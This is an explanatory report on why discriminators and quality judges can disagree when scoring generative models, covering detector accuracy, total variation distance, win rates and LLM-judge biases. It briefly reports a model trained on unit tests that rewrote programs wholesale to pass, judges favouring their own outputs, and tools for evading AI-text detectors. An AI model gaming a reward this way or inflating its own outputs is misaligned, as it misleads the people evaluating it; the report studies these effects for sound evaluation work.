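# When a discriminator and a quality judge disagree about whether a model has improved

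## The two kinds of score and how they can conflict

Developers of generative models, which produce text, images, code or other material, rely on two kinds of score to tell whether a change has improved a model. A discriminator is a classifier that guesses whether an output came from the model or from a reference source, usually human work. The more often it guesses right, the less the model's output resembles the reference. A quality judge is a person, another model or a test that scores how good an output is. Because models learn to write, translate and program from human examples, developers have usually expected the two scores to improve together, and they often do. But the same change can improve one score and worsen the other, and developers must then work out which score, if either, still measures the improvement they wanted.

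### One model, two new versions

Suppose a company has a language model that writes a short story from a one-line prompt. The company fine-tunes the model twice from the same starting point, each time continuing its training on a narrower task. Version D is rewarded for stories that a discriminator classifies as human-written. Version J is rewarded for stories that a judge, a second language model, prefers to a human writer's story on the same prompt. The company then tests the original model and both versions with a new discriminator and a new judge that weren't used in training. The figures below are invented.

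| Model | Discriminator's accuracy | Win rate against human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 20% |
| Version D | 60% | 12% |
| Version J | 95% | 45% |

The discriminator sees an even mix of model and human stories, so guessing would give 50%. The win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which the judge prefers the model's story to the human one. Version D is much closer to human writing than the original but wins less often. Version J wins more than twice as often as the original, but the discriminator now errs on only one story in twenty.

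Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this in *Right in the Right Way*. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,000 writing prompts from Reddit, each with a human story. They then trained one version on a judge's preferences alone, another on a discriminator alone, and a third on the two signals multiplied together. Training on the judge raised the win rate against human stories but made the model's stories less varied and less human-like. The discriminator-trained version kept the human-like features but did poorly with the judge. The combined training raised the win rate from 2% to 22%, and its stories were more diverse and more human-like than those of the judge-trained version.

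Damani and colleagues' study differs from the invented case in how it measures closeness to human writing. They had a language model label 200 stories for fifteen features, such as genre, tone and pacing, and compared the label frequencies with those in human stories. A discriminator might have picked up differences that those labels leave out.

### What the terms mean

Every discriminator compares the model's outputs with a *reference distribution*, which is the range of outputs in the reference source and how often each occurs. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, point out that experts can define the reference, so it need not represent human work in general. Damani and colleagues kept the Reddit stories with high comment scores as their reference, so "human-like" in their experiment means something like "similar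 to what popular Reddit authors write". If the reference were the work of published novelists, the same model's stories might be easy to spot.

*Detectability* is how far a discriminator's accuracy exceeds chance on an even mix of model and reference outputs. It was 30 percentage points for the original storyteller and 10 for Version D. The figure depends on the discriminator as well as the model, because a stronger classifier might find differences that the company's missed. Only the *optimal discriminator*, the best possible classifier for the two sources, would use all the differences, and it is a mathematical ideal that nobody can normally build.

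A *detector* is a discriminator trained once on earlier material and then left unchanged. Commercial services that flag AI-written text are a familiar example. Raschka explains in a tutorial on building a detector that its score is the classifier's estimate relative to its training data, and should not be read as a general probability that a machine wrote the text.

A model's output can therefore pass a detector and still be distinguishable from human text. In *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, the developer Rosmine (2026) trained models to match the distribution of a collection of web documents and reports that Pangram, a commercial detector, scored a sample of 100 outputs as 100% human-written. Rosmine also found that 8.1% of the texts from this kind of training contained non-English characters, against 0.1% of the human texts, a difference that Pangram's score did not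 reveal. A classifier that attributed texts with non-English characters to the model and all others to humans would be right about 54% of the time on an equal mix of the two, slightly better than chance.

The other kind of score comes from a *quality judge*. Some judges score one output at a time, and others choose between two. A *verifier* is a quality judge that checks success mechanically, for example by running unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code gives the right results. Verifiers suit tasks where success is clearly defined. There is no unit test for a good story, so Damani and colleagues used a language model's preferences to score stories and called the result a proxy reward.

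Authors use the term "discriminator" in different ways, which can be confusing. *Open-Domain Text Evaluation via Contrastive Distribution Methods* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses "discriminator-based metrics" for classifiers that learn to score quality, such as the coherence of a dialogue. In this report, such a classifier is a quality judge, whatever its architecture, because it rates how good the text is rather than predicting who produced it.

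Win rates can cause similar confusion because their meaning depends on the developer's goal. Rosmine doubles the win rate against human text and treats 1.0, a 50% win rate, as the optimum, since the training aims to match human writing. A model that beats the human text 90% of the time has missed that target, but the same win rate would be excellent as a measure of quality.

*Diversity* is how much of the reference distribution's variety the model's outputs cover. Judges tend to miss it. Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a model that copies sentences from its training data. Human raters approve each sentence, although the model can produce nothing new. A storyteller that sent every customer the same excellent story would also score well.

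The *target* is the improvement that the developer actually wants. For the story company, it might be that readers finish the stories and come back for more. A *proxy* is a measurable score that stands in for the target. Detectability and win rate are both proxies, and neither is the true standard by default. Closeness to human writing would be most of the target if the company wanted realistic amateur fiction to train editors on, but if it wanted to attract readers, closeness might matter only as much as they care about it.

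### Four possible verdicts

Each score can move in either direction after a change, which gives four combinations.

| | Judged better than before | Judged worse than before |
|---|---|---|
| **Harder to tell from human work** | Both scores better | Conflict: more human-like, lower quality score (Version D) |
| **Easier to tell from human work** | Conflict: higher quality score, less human-like (Version J) | Both scores worse |

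Rosmine's main comparison belongs in the upper left. The baseline was a 14-billion-parameter model with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce individual examples. Rosmine's method halved the baseline's distance from human text, from 0.037 to 0.018. This distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the content of two collections of documents and is zero when their distributions are identical. The method also raised the win rate against human text from about 25% to 40%. These are the developer's own figures for a proprietary method, though Rosmine favored the baseline somewhat by using its best result on each measure across many settings.

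The table records changes, so the cell a comparison falls in depends on which version the developer starts from. A move from Version J to Version D falls in the upper right, and the reverse move falls in the lower left. The two cells still deserve separate treatment, because a developer who made the model easier to spot while trying to raise the judge's score has a different fault to look for than one who lost quality while trying to imitate people.

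### Where the two scores came from

Telling machine from human is the older idea. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with an unseen man and woman and tries to decide which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

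Turing also considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called the objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well. His answer applies only to machines that succeed. If a machine fails, the interrogator's verdict doesn't show whether it failed because it lacked ability or because it was unlike a person.

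Half a century later, machine translation researchers turned the idea into a routine metric. In *A machine learning approach to the automatic evaluation of machine translation*, Corston-Oliver, Gamon and Brockett (2001) assumed that better translation systems produce output more like human text. They trained decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions, on 180,000 English sentences, half from human translations of software manuals and half from Microsoft's Spanish-to-English system. The best tree classified 82.89% of 20,000 further sentences correctly. They planned to build a new classifier at each stage of the system's development, expecting accuracy to fall as the translations improved. The classifier never saw the Spanish, so the method measured only fluency, and a smooth sentence with the wrong meaning could pass.

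Albrecht and Hwa (2007), in *A Re-examination of Machine Learning Approaches for Sentence-Level MT Evaluation*, explain that this design is attractive because the developer already knows the source of every sentence and need not pay anyone to rate quality. They tested it on Chinese-to-English translations that human judges had scored. Among classifiers that told human from machine translations with close to 80% accuracy, correlation with the human quality scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.35. Classification accuracy and agreement with human scores were related, but a developer could make the classifier more accurate without making it a better measure of quality. A model trained directly on human ratings did better.

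By then Amigó, Giménez and colleagues (2006), in *MT Evaluation*, had given the two standards separate names. "Human likeness" was the extent to which a human translator could have produced a translation, and "human acceptability" was the extent to which people would accept it. In translating a restaurant booking, one system used "seats" where every human translator wrote "table". Raters accepted the sentence, although it did not resemble any of the human versions. Amigó and colleagues concluded that likeness guarantees acceptability, but not the reverse. If that held everywhere, the upper right cell of the table would be empty. Their evidence was narrower than their conclusion. They had 94 sentences for the comparison with human ratings, and they measured likeness by overlap with a set of human translations, which a sentence can hardly achieve without also being roughly correct.

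Discriminators gained a second role in 2014 with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones, each training against the other. In *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, Borji (2018) warned that judging these models by whether their images fool people can favour a model that covers only a small part of the data.

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, Kannan and Vinyals (2017) trained a discriminator to tell human replies from those of Smart Reply, the Google feature that suggests answers to emails. It was right 62.5% of the time. It detected replies of the wrong length and the overuse of stock phrases such as "Thank you", two weaknesses that people had already noticed. The discriminator also gave high scores to long replies that made little sense.

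Kannan and Vinyals wrote that they had no evidence that a model that fooled the discriminator more often would also do better with human raters, and they described a case that suggested otherwise. A system can draw its reply at random according to the model's probabilities, or it can search for the most probable reply. Random draws were harder for the discriminator to spot, but people generally found that some search gave better replies, which puts this case in the lower left cell of the table. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017) cautioned that low discriminator accuracy may result from a good model or a bad discriminator.

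For most of this period, the usual quality judge was either a person, who was slow and expensive, or a formula that counted the words an output shared with a reference text. The formulas work badly for stories and conversation, where two good answers may share almost no words. In 2023, researchers began to use large language models as judges. Lu and colleagues describe an early example, G-Eval (also known as GPTEval), which uses GPT-4 to produce its scores. A model judge needs no reference text and can score thousands of outputs in a day, which made quality scores nearly as cheap as discriminator scores. However, model judges have biases, including a bias toward machine-written text.

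### Why developers need to settle the conflict

A developer who uses both scores will eventually have to choose between versions that the scores rank differently. Rosmine compared the 14-billion-parameter model with four well-known ones, including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6. Its distance from the human test documents was 0.018, compared with 0.11 to 0.17 for the others. Its win rate against human text was about 37%, compared with 92% to 98% for the others. Rosmine's model therefore ranks first by distance and last by the judge's win rate. Rosmine rightly calls the comparison unfair in both directions, since the other models had not been trained to match those documents and the judge was itself a language model.

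When a score is used as a training reward, the conflict affects more than which version is chosen, because training pushes the model towards whatever raises that score. Damani and colleagues saw this in a second task, in which they told the model to repair faulty Python programs without rewriting them from scratch. Training on unit tests alone raised the share of programs that passed, but the model began rewriting them entirely, which leaves a programmer with unfamiliar code to check. Training on a discriminator alone produced small, human-looking edits but did not improve correctness. The Kempner Institute's *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* describes a related trade-off as typical, in which training on a verifier improves accuracy but worsens perplexity (a measure that rises as the model gives less probability to real text).

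To fix this, Damani and colleagues multiplied the two rewards, so a program gets no reward for resembling human work unless it passes its tests. On the repair task, this raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as a human programmer's. Multiplying the rewards also ranks correctness above resemblance, which is easy to defend when the verifier is a set of unit tests. In the story experiment, a language model's preference replaced the verifier, so the same formula gives priority to a judge whose reliability is in question.

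## What a discriminator's score measures

The accuracy of the best possible discriminator depends only on how much the model's distribution overlaps the reference distribution.

### The best possible guess

Suppose someone flips a fair coin to decide whether to draw an output, x, from the reference source or from the model, and then shows x to a discriminator. Let r(x) be the probability that the reference source produces x, and m(x) the probability that the model does. Bayes' rule turns these into the probability that x came from the reference source:

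P(reference, given x) = r(x) / (r(x) + m(x))

The coin's probabilities of one half cancel out, so the result is above one half exactly when r(x) is larger than m(x). The optimal discriminator therefore picks the source that gives the output the higher probability. Hashimoto and colleagues prove from this that once the two probabilities are known, no further analysis of style or content would improve the discriminator's guess.

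The accuracy of this rule follows from some arithmetic. The rule is right whenever x came from the source with the higher probability, and each source supplies half of the outputs. The accuracy is therefore half the sum, over all possible outputs, of the larger of r(x) and m(x). The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. Over all outputs the averages add up to 1. The half-gaps add up to the *total variation distance* (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. Halving the total gives:

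accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

The best discriminator is right half the time when the two distributions are identical (a TV of 0) and always right when they have no outputs in common (a TV of 1). If one source supplies more outputs than the other, the formula gives the highest possible *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates on the two sources.

Suppose a discriminator sees only how a story ends, and there are three kinds of ending. The figures in this example are invented.

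| Ending | Human writers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Sad | 30% | 25% | 35% |
| Open | 20% | 5% | 35% |

Model A differs from the human writers by 20, 5 and 15 percentage points. Half the sum is 20 points, so TV is 0.20 and the best possible accuracy is 60%. The optimal discriminator attributes happy endings to the model and all others to people. It is right for 70% of the model's stories and 50% of the human ones, which also averages to 60%. Its guesses are more reliable for open endings, which have an 80% chance of coming from a person (20 out of 25), than for happy endings, which have a 58% chance of coming from the model (70 out of 120).

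### A distance with no direction

Model B also differs from the human writers by 20, 5 and 15 points, so the best discriminator again reaches 60%. But unlike Model A, Model B writes fewer happy endings than people do and more open ones. If readers like open endings, Model B may be better than the human writers and Model A worse. The accuracy is the same for both models because the formula uses absolute differences. It would also be the same if the human and model columns were swapped.

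Discriminators can separate two human sources just as easily. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) trained a small neural network to tell apart papers from different subject categories at a machine learning conference. Their test detected the difference between the "Bayes" and "Deep" categories every time, but this doesn't mean that one category's papers were better written.

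The distance also counts every difference, however trivial. If a model ended every story with two blank spaces and no human writer did, TV would be 1 and the best discriminator would never err, even if the stories were otherwise identical. Its accuracy would stay at 100% while the developer repaired the model's plots, dialogue and grammar, because the spaces would still identify every story the model wrote. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (Lesort, Stoian and colleagues, 2018) raises a similar worry that visual artifacts may make generated images too easy to tell from real ones.

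Researchers who build detectors therefore try to remove the cues they consider trivial. Machine answers tend to be longer than human ones, so *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) pairs each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) removes section titles, bullet points, asterisks and stock openings such as "Certainly!" from machine texts. Some cues remain by accident. In the corpus for *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), half of the human passages come from novels, and some of the older novels contain no full stops. A standard readability formula rates the human novel excerpts at an average school grade of 45, against 8 to 10 for the machine versions. A classifier could identify some of those excerpts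 from their punctuation alone.

Cleaning the texts before the comparison changes what the score measures. The discriminator now compares the cleaned texts, and the distance between them can't be larger than the distance between the originals. A developer who strips out bullet points has decided that they don't matter, which is a judgment about quality.

Accuracy also rises with the amount of material the discriminator classifies at once. Suppose it is given a set of independent stories and the information that they all came from human writers or all from Model A. Its best accuracy is 60% with one story, 64.5% with two, and about 80% with ten. As the number grows, the best accuracy approaches 100% for any two distributions that differ at all. Longer texts have a similar effect, because each additional sentence can add evidence and the optimal discriminator can ignore any that adds none. *On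 the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) quotes an argument by Chakraborty and colleagues that detection remains possible as machine text approaches human quality, but needs larger samples.

Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero, a commercial detector, missed 4.5% of the blog passages written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 13.8% of those under 50 words. If a new version of a model writes shorter stories, a discriminator may become less accurate even though the writing is no more human in any other way. Accuracies are comparable only if the discriminators saw texts of similar length and the same number of texts at a time.

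### What a real discriminator can show

Nobody knows the probability that human writers would produce a particular story, so a real discriminator has to rely on the features it has learned. Apart from sampling error, its accuracy can't exceed the optimal accuracy, so twice its accuracy minus 1 is a lower bound on TV. If a discriminator is right 60% of the time, TV is at least 0.20 and might be much higher.

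Sad endings make up 30% of human stories and 25% of Model A's, so a discriminator given only whether an ending was sad would be at most 52.5% accurate, compared with 60% with full information. If Model A had written sad endings exactly 30% of the time, this discriminator would have done no better than chance, whatever the model's other endings were like. Hashimoto and colleagues state the general rule that a discriminator restricted to certain features may show that a model is poor but "cannot certify that it is good", where "good" means close to the reference distribution.

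They also put a limit on the loss. If the features leave I bits of uncertainty about the optimal discriminator's verdict, the best classifier using those features is at most 1 − 2^(−I) less accurate than the optimal one. With 0.1 bits of uncertainty, accuracy could be up to about 7 percentage points lower. However, nobody can calculate I without knowing the optimal verdicts, so the limit doesn't help a developer certify a match.

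It is easy to leave the prompt out of a discriminator's input. Baidya and colleagues gave their detectors answers without the questions, and Corston-Oliver and colleagues gave their classifier translations without the Spanish originals. Such a discriminator would do no better than chance against a model whose answers were indistinguishable from human ones but didn't match the questions.

Human examiners have a different blind spot, since they know roughly what people write but not what the model can write. Hashimoto and colleagues imagine a reference source that picks sentences from a set with equal probability. An examiner who sees one sentence at a time can only check whether it belongs to the set, so they would do no better than chance against either a perfect model or one that always produced the same sentence from the set. If the set had 100 sentences, the optimal discriminator would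 identify the one-sentence model with 99.5% accuracy. Hashimoto and colleagues combined human ratings with the model's own probabilities to get closer to this optimal discriminator.

### The classifier two-sample test

A discriminator's accuracy on a finite set of outputs also contains luck. The classifier two-sample test, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab analyzed, separates luck from a real difference in five steps:

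1. Collect equal numbers of outputs from the model and the reference source, and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to estimate the probability that an output came from each source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Calculate how often luck alone would produce an accuracy at least that high. If the probability is below a chosen level, often 5%, conclude that the two sources differ.

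If the sources are identical, the labels are unpredictable and each guess has a 1/2 chance of being correct. For a large test set of n outputs, the accuracy then approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 1,000 test outputs, an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. With 100, the threshold is about 58.2%.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the test's power, which is its probability of detecting a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is 60%, the power is about 64% with 100 test outputs and 99% with 400. If the true accuracy is 52%, the power is only about 35% even with 1,000. A flexible classifier can detect subtler differences but needs more outputs for training, which leaves fewer for the test when a developer has a fixed supply.

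A negative result is weak evidence that a model matches its reference, because the test set may have been too small or the classifier may have missed the features that differ. A positive result can also mislead, because with enough outputs, even a difference that no reader would notice becomes statistically significant. The classifier's accuracy is more informative than whether the result is significant. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also recommend inspecting the outputs that the classifier labeled most confidently, because they show where the two sources differ.

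Accuracy ignores the classifier's confidence, so a guess made with 51% confidence counts as much as one made with 99%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) proposes a test that uses the classifier's probabilities directly. The odds that a perfectly trained classifier assigns to an output equal the ratio r(x)/m(x) multiplied by a constant that depends on the two sample sizes and is 1 when they are equal. In the story example, an open ending has an 80% chance of being human, or odds of four to one, which matches the ratio because human writers produce open endings four times as often as Model A.

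### Detectors and retrained discriminators

The two-sample test trains a new classifier on the model's current outputs, while a detector still applies the rule it learned earlier, which may not fit a new model.

In the story-endings example, a detector trained on Model A learns to attribute happy endings to the model and all others to people. If the company replaces Model A with Model B, that rule is right for only 30% of Model B's stories and 50% of the human ones. The detector's accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, which is worse than chance, even though Model B is exactly as far from human writing as Model A was. A discriminator retrained on Model B's stories could learn the reverse rule and reach 60% again.

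Jabarian and Imas observed something similar with an open-source detector trained on the output of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They report its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher machine score than a randomly chosen human text, where 0.5 is chance. On news articles by four models from 2024 and 2025, the AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.47, so the detector tended to rate the human articles as more machine-like. This does not show that the newer models' articles were more human-like than those written by people.

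Sometimes a detector still ranks new texts well, but its cut-off fails. Baidya and colleagues trained a detector based on DeBERTa, a pre-trained language model, to recognize ChatGPT's answers to questions from several fields. They then tested it on answers by Mistral-7B, a small open model, to questions from a Reddit forum. The detector still ranked most machine answers above most human ones, with an AUROC of 0.88. But its accuracy fell to 57% because it gave human answers an average machine probability of 85%, and so labeled nearly everything as machine-written.

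When a detector's accuracy falls between two versions of a model, the new version may have moved closer to human writing or only away from what the detector learned. If a discriminator retrained on the new version regains the lost accuracy, the model's writing is still distinguishable from human writing and the old detector was out of date. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the new discriminator may have missed something too. Retrained discriminators compared across versions should also have the same design and amount of training data, because otherwise a change in accuracy might come from the discriminator.

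### How well current detectors work and transfer

The best commercial detectors are very accurate on ordinary machine text. In August 2025, Jabarian and Imas tested three of them (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and the GPT-2-era detector on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and novels, and on machine-written counterparts. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a matching passage for every human one. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 0.8% of the human passages in any genre and missed at most 2% of the machine passages from any model. GPTZero's highest rates were 2.4% and 7%. The older detector wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre.

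On news articles, Pangram flagged fewer than 0.1% of the human passages and missed at most 0.33% of any model's. If those rates held on new articles, the lower bound from the previous pages would put TV above 0.99, so the distributions of model and human articles would hardly overlap. A developer couldn't infer from this whether the models' articles were any good.

The error rates are somewhat too low, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best cut-off for each detector and genre using the same passages they scored. With a common cut-off of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of each model's passages. The change worsened OriginalityAI's results much more, and it missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages. Jabarian and Imas expect all these results to change as models and detectors develop.

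Rewriting machine text weakens some detectors. When Jabarian and Imas passed the machine texts through StealthGPT, a tool for evading detection, GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres, while Pangram's miss rate remained low. Baidya and colleagues had a small Qwen model rewrite ChatGPT's answers to sound more human. A light rewrite made the answers easier to detect in nine of ten combinations of detector and dataset, perhaps because the Qwen model added patterns of its own. A heavier rewrite lowered the AUROC in eight of the ten. All of these detectors were trained on ordinary ChatGPT answers, so the lower scores don't show that the rewritten text was closer to human writing.

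Detectors trained on a narrow range of text often fail outside it. Xia and colleagues collected 12,000 human texts (scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions) and had seven language models write counterparts using six prompt styles, making 516,000 texts in all. They trained a separate detector for each combination of model, prompt style and kind of text, then tested it on texts that differed in one of the three. Baidya and colleagues ran comparable tests on older and mostly smaller models. The table shows some of the larger drops in performance.

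| Study | Change between training and testing | Same conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | From abstracts to news | Near-perfect accuracy | Accuracy as low as 57% |
| Xia and colleagues | To or from prompts that include three human examples | Near-perfect accuracy | Accuracy of 80–89% |
| Baidya and colleagues | From ChatGPT's answers in several fields to Mistral-7B's answers on Reddit questions (RoBERTa detector) | 97% accuracy | 80% accuracy |
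| Baidya and colleagues | From Llama 2's answers to Llama 3.1's (simple classifier using numerical summaries of each text) | AUROC of 0.99 | AUROC of 0.82 |

A change in the kind of text seems to hurt a detector more than a change of model. Baidya and colleagues' RoBERTa detector, trained only on ChatGPT, kept an AUROC of at least 0.976 on answers by five other models when the questions came from the same collection. But Xia and colleagues found that detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text from Llama. Geng and Poibeau also cite a test in which the Binoculars detector had an AUROC of only 0.55 on text from Claude but at least 0.88 on text from several other models.

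The result for prompts matters most to a developer comparing versions of one model. Changing only the instructions, while keeping the same model and kind of text, lowered accuracy by at least ten points. A discriminator's score therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and settings. Geng and Poibeau argue that detectors usually target only a subset of what a language model can write, probably the text it produces from the most common and direct prompts.

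Xia and colleagues looked for the causes by checking whether losses in accuracy correlated with shifts in 80 linguistic features, such as verb tense and pronoun frequency. No single feature explained the losses. Two detector designs trained on the same texts also appeared to rely on different cues. When the test model changed, for instance, accuracy correlated more strongly with the use of "it" for detectors built on RoBERTa (0.39) than for those built on DeBERTa (0.24). These are only correlations, but they suggest that a change to a model could make its text harder for one detector to spot and easier for another.

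## What a quality judge's score measures

A quality judge's score for a model is an average over the model's outputs. The score ranks the model above or below another source of outputs, which a discriminator's accuracy cannot do, but it doesn't show how similar the two sources are.

### An average over outputs

Suppose a judge gives every output x a rating q(x). The model's score is the average rating, weighted by the probability m(x) that the model produces each output:

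score = Σ m(x) q(x)

The sum runs over all possible outputs, and a developer estimates it by rating a sample.

In the story-endings example, suppose a judge gives a story 5 points out of 10 for a happy ending, 6 for a sad one and 8 for an open one. These ratings are invented, like the frequencies. The human writers then average 5.9, Model A 5.4 and Model B 6.4. The best discriminator was 60% accurate against either model, but the judge places Model A below the human writers and Model B above them.

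However, the judge's score doesn't measure how far a model is from the human writers. A model that ended every story sadly would score 6.0, only 0.1 more than the human writers, although its TV from them would be 0.70 and the best discriminator would be right 85% of the time. Two judges can also rank the endings the same way but rank the models differently, because the gaps between scores depend on how each judge uses the scale. If the judge gave sad endings 7.9 points instead of 6, the endings would keep their order, but the all-sad model would overtake Model B, by 7.9 to about 7.1.

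The formula also shows why judges tend to miss a lack of diversity. A judge who sees one story at a time rates it without considering the model's other stories, so a model that always wrote the same open-ended story would get the highest possible score, 8. *AI is Misled by GenAI* (Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban) describes a similar pattern, the "LLM creativity paradox", in which language models' answers often get high ratings for originality but resemble one another more than people's answers do.

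A judge can penalize repetition if it rates each response against the whole collection. In *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) analyzed ratings of unusual uses for a shoe or a fork. The two human raters based their ratings partly on how rare each idea was among all the responses. Under such a rule, an idea scores lower the more often the model repeats it, so the score depends on the model's distribution as well as on the idea.

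### Two readings of a win rate

A win rate is also an average. Each output's rating is its chance of beating an output from the reference source, with a tie counting as half a win. Suppose the judge always prefers an open ending to a sad one and a sad ending to a happy one. A happy ending beats none of the human stories and ties with half of them, so its rating is 25%. A sad ending's rating is 65% and an open ending's is 90%. Averaging these ratings over each model's endings gives Model A a win rate of 38% and Model B a win rate of 62%.

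If a model's distribution were identical to the reference distribution, its win rate would be exactly 50%, whatever the judge's taste. Both stories in a pair would come from the same distribution, so neither source could have an advantage. (The judge must see each pair in both orders, in case it favors whichever story comes first.)

A win rate of 70% is therefore better than 50% if the aim is quality, but as far off target as 30% if the aim, like Rosmine's, is to match human work. A 50% win rate is necessary for a match but doesn't guarantee one. For example, a model that wrote 61.5% happy endings, 38.5% open ones and no sad ones would also win half of its comparisons under this judge, but its TV distance from the human writers would be 0.30.

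In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) train a model to continue documents, and a judge compares its continuations with the original text and with a rewritten version. They aim for quality rather than an exact match with the original, which they argue isn't always desirable because some human text is unsafe, false or badly written. The win rate of up to 86.3% that they report for quality is instead against a model with standard training, so 50% would mean that the new method had made no difference the judge could detect.

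### What each kind of judge can check

A verifier is reliable within narrow limits. IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts, includes instructions such as a ban on commas. A program can check for commas without error, but it can't measure whether the text is worth reading. Unit tests are similarly limited because they cover only the behavior someone thought to test.

Expert readers can assess qualities that no program can, but they often need training to agree. The two raters in Domanti and colleagues' study trained intensively and reached an agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Experts do not always prefer human work. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert writers compared human passages with AI imitations and gave their reasons, then discussed what it meant to have preferred the AI's writing. The form used for *Art or Artifice?* (2023) asks experts to rank four stories and guess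 whether an experienced writer, an amateur or an AI wrote each one. With both answers, a researcher can check whether the experts marked down stories they believed an AI had written.

Crowd raters are ordinary readers recruited in larger numbers. They can report whether they enjoyed a story, which may be closer to what a story company wants than an expert's opinion. Their ratings vary a lot from person to person, so a developer needs many ratings per story to measure a small difference.

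A model judge can attempt any of these checks at little cost, but how well it does them depends on the model. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve models whether programs would pass particular unit tests, then compared the answers with the real results. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, and the smallest Gemma 3 model 46%.

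Model judges also use rating scales differently from people. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, trained classifiers to tell whether a person or a model had produced a set of scores, without seeing any written comments. When each judgment scored several qualities, an ordinary text classifier was right almost every time. On peer reviews from a machine learning conference, its F1 score, which falls with both missed detections and false alarms, was 96 out of 100. It did poorly when each judgment was a single score. If a developer replaces human raters with a model, the new scores may therefore not be comparable with the old ones, even if both put the outputs in a similar order.

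### Length, completeness and self-preference

*BiasScope* (2026) lists several known biases in model judges. They may favor text that cites authorities or has a particular emotional tone, or rate the same text differently when told that it is a revised draft. Length is one of the most familiar biases. Domanti and colleagues tested its effect on 4,813 ideas for using a shoe or a fork. 81 students produced 1,265 of the ideas, and ChatGPT-4o produced the rest. ChatGPT-4o then rated all the ideas for originality, first in full and then cut down to the core idea. For example, a response describing a "portable Zen garden" with sand, pebbles and a rake made of toothpicks would be cut to "portable Zen garden". The table gives average ratings out of 5.

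| Source of the ideas | Human raters, full response | ChatGPT-4o, full response | ChatGPT-4o, core idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1.99 | 3.49 | 2.06 |
| More original half of the students | 2.11 | 3.07 | 2.78 |
| Less original half of the students | 1.96 | 2.37 | 2.04 |

When ChatGPT-4o rated the full responses, it scored its own ideas above those of both groups of students. When it rated the core ideas, it scored the more original students clearly highest and its own ideas level with the other group's. Two other automatic raters, both fine-tuned on human ratings, also stopped ranking ChatGPT-4o first.

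The human raters did not score the shortened ideas, so the experiment doesn't show that the lower ratings are correct. Some of the details cut may have made an idea more original. Domanti and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which one of the same automatic raters still preferred machine ideas after similar shortening.

Length can't explain every preference for machine text. The model reviewers in *LLM-REVal* (2025) favored research papers written by language models, although those papers were shorter than the human ones. The machine-written papers also had a more varied vocabulary and longer, more complex words.

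A judge can also wrongly reward text for seeming complete. Tan and colleagues' judge had to choose the better of two continuations of a document, each 128 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The limit cut many continuations off, so an abrupt ending was not a fault. In the judge's early decisions, they found that it tended to choose continuations that seemed finished over ones that fitted the preceding text. They report that it helped to train the judge further on pairs in which another model had deliberately spoiled one continuation. They give no figure for the size of the bias, and they observed it in one small judge, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

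Judges may also favor their own outputs. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested eight models on a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had chosen between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models. Three of the others tended to underrate their own answers.

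Self-preference may not explain all of that difference. People preferred GPT-4's answer in about 88% of the pairs, and many of the pairs it lost may have been close. A judge unrelated to GPT-4 could also have got those wrong by rewarding the features that usually made GPT-4's answers better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test. On the same questions, it compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answers with how often it prefers wrong answers from a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

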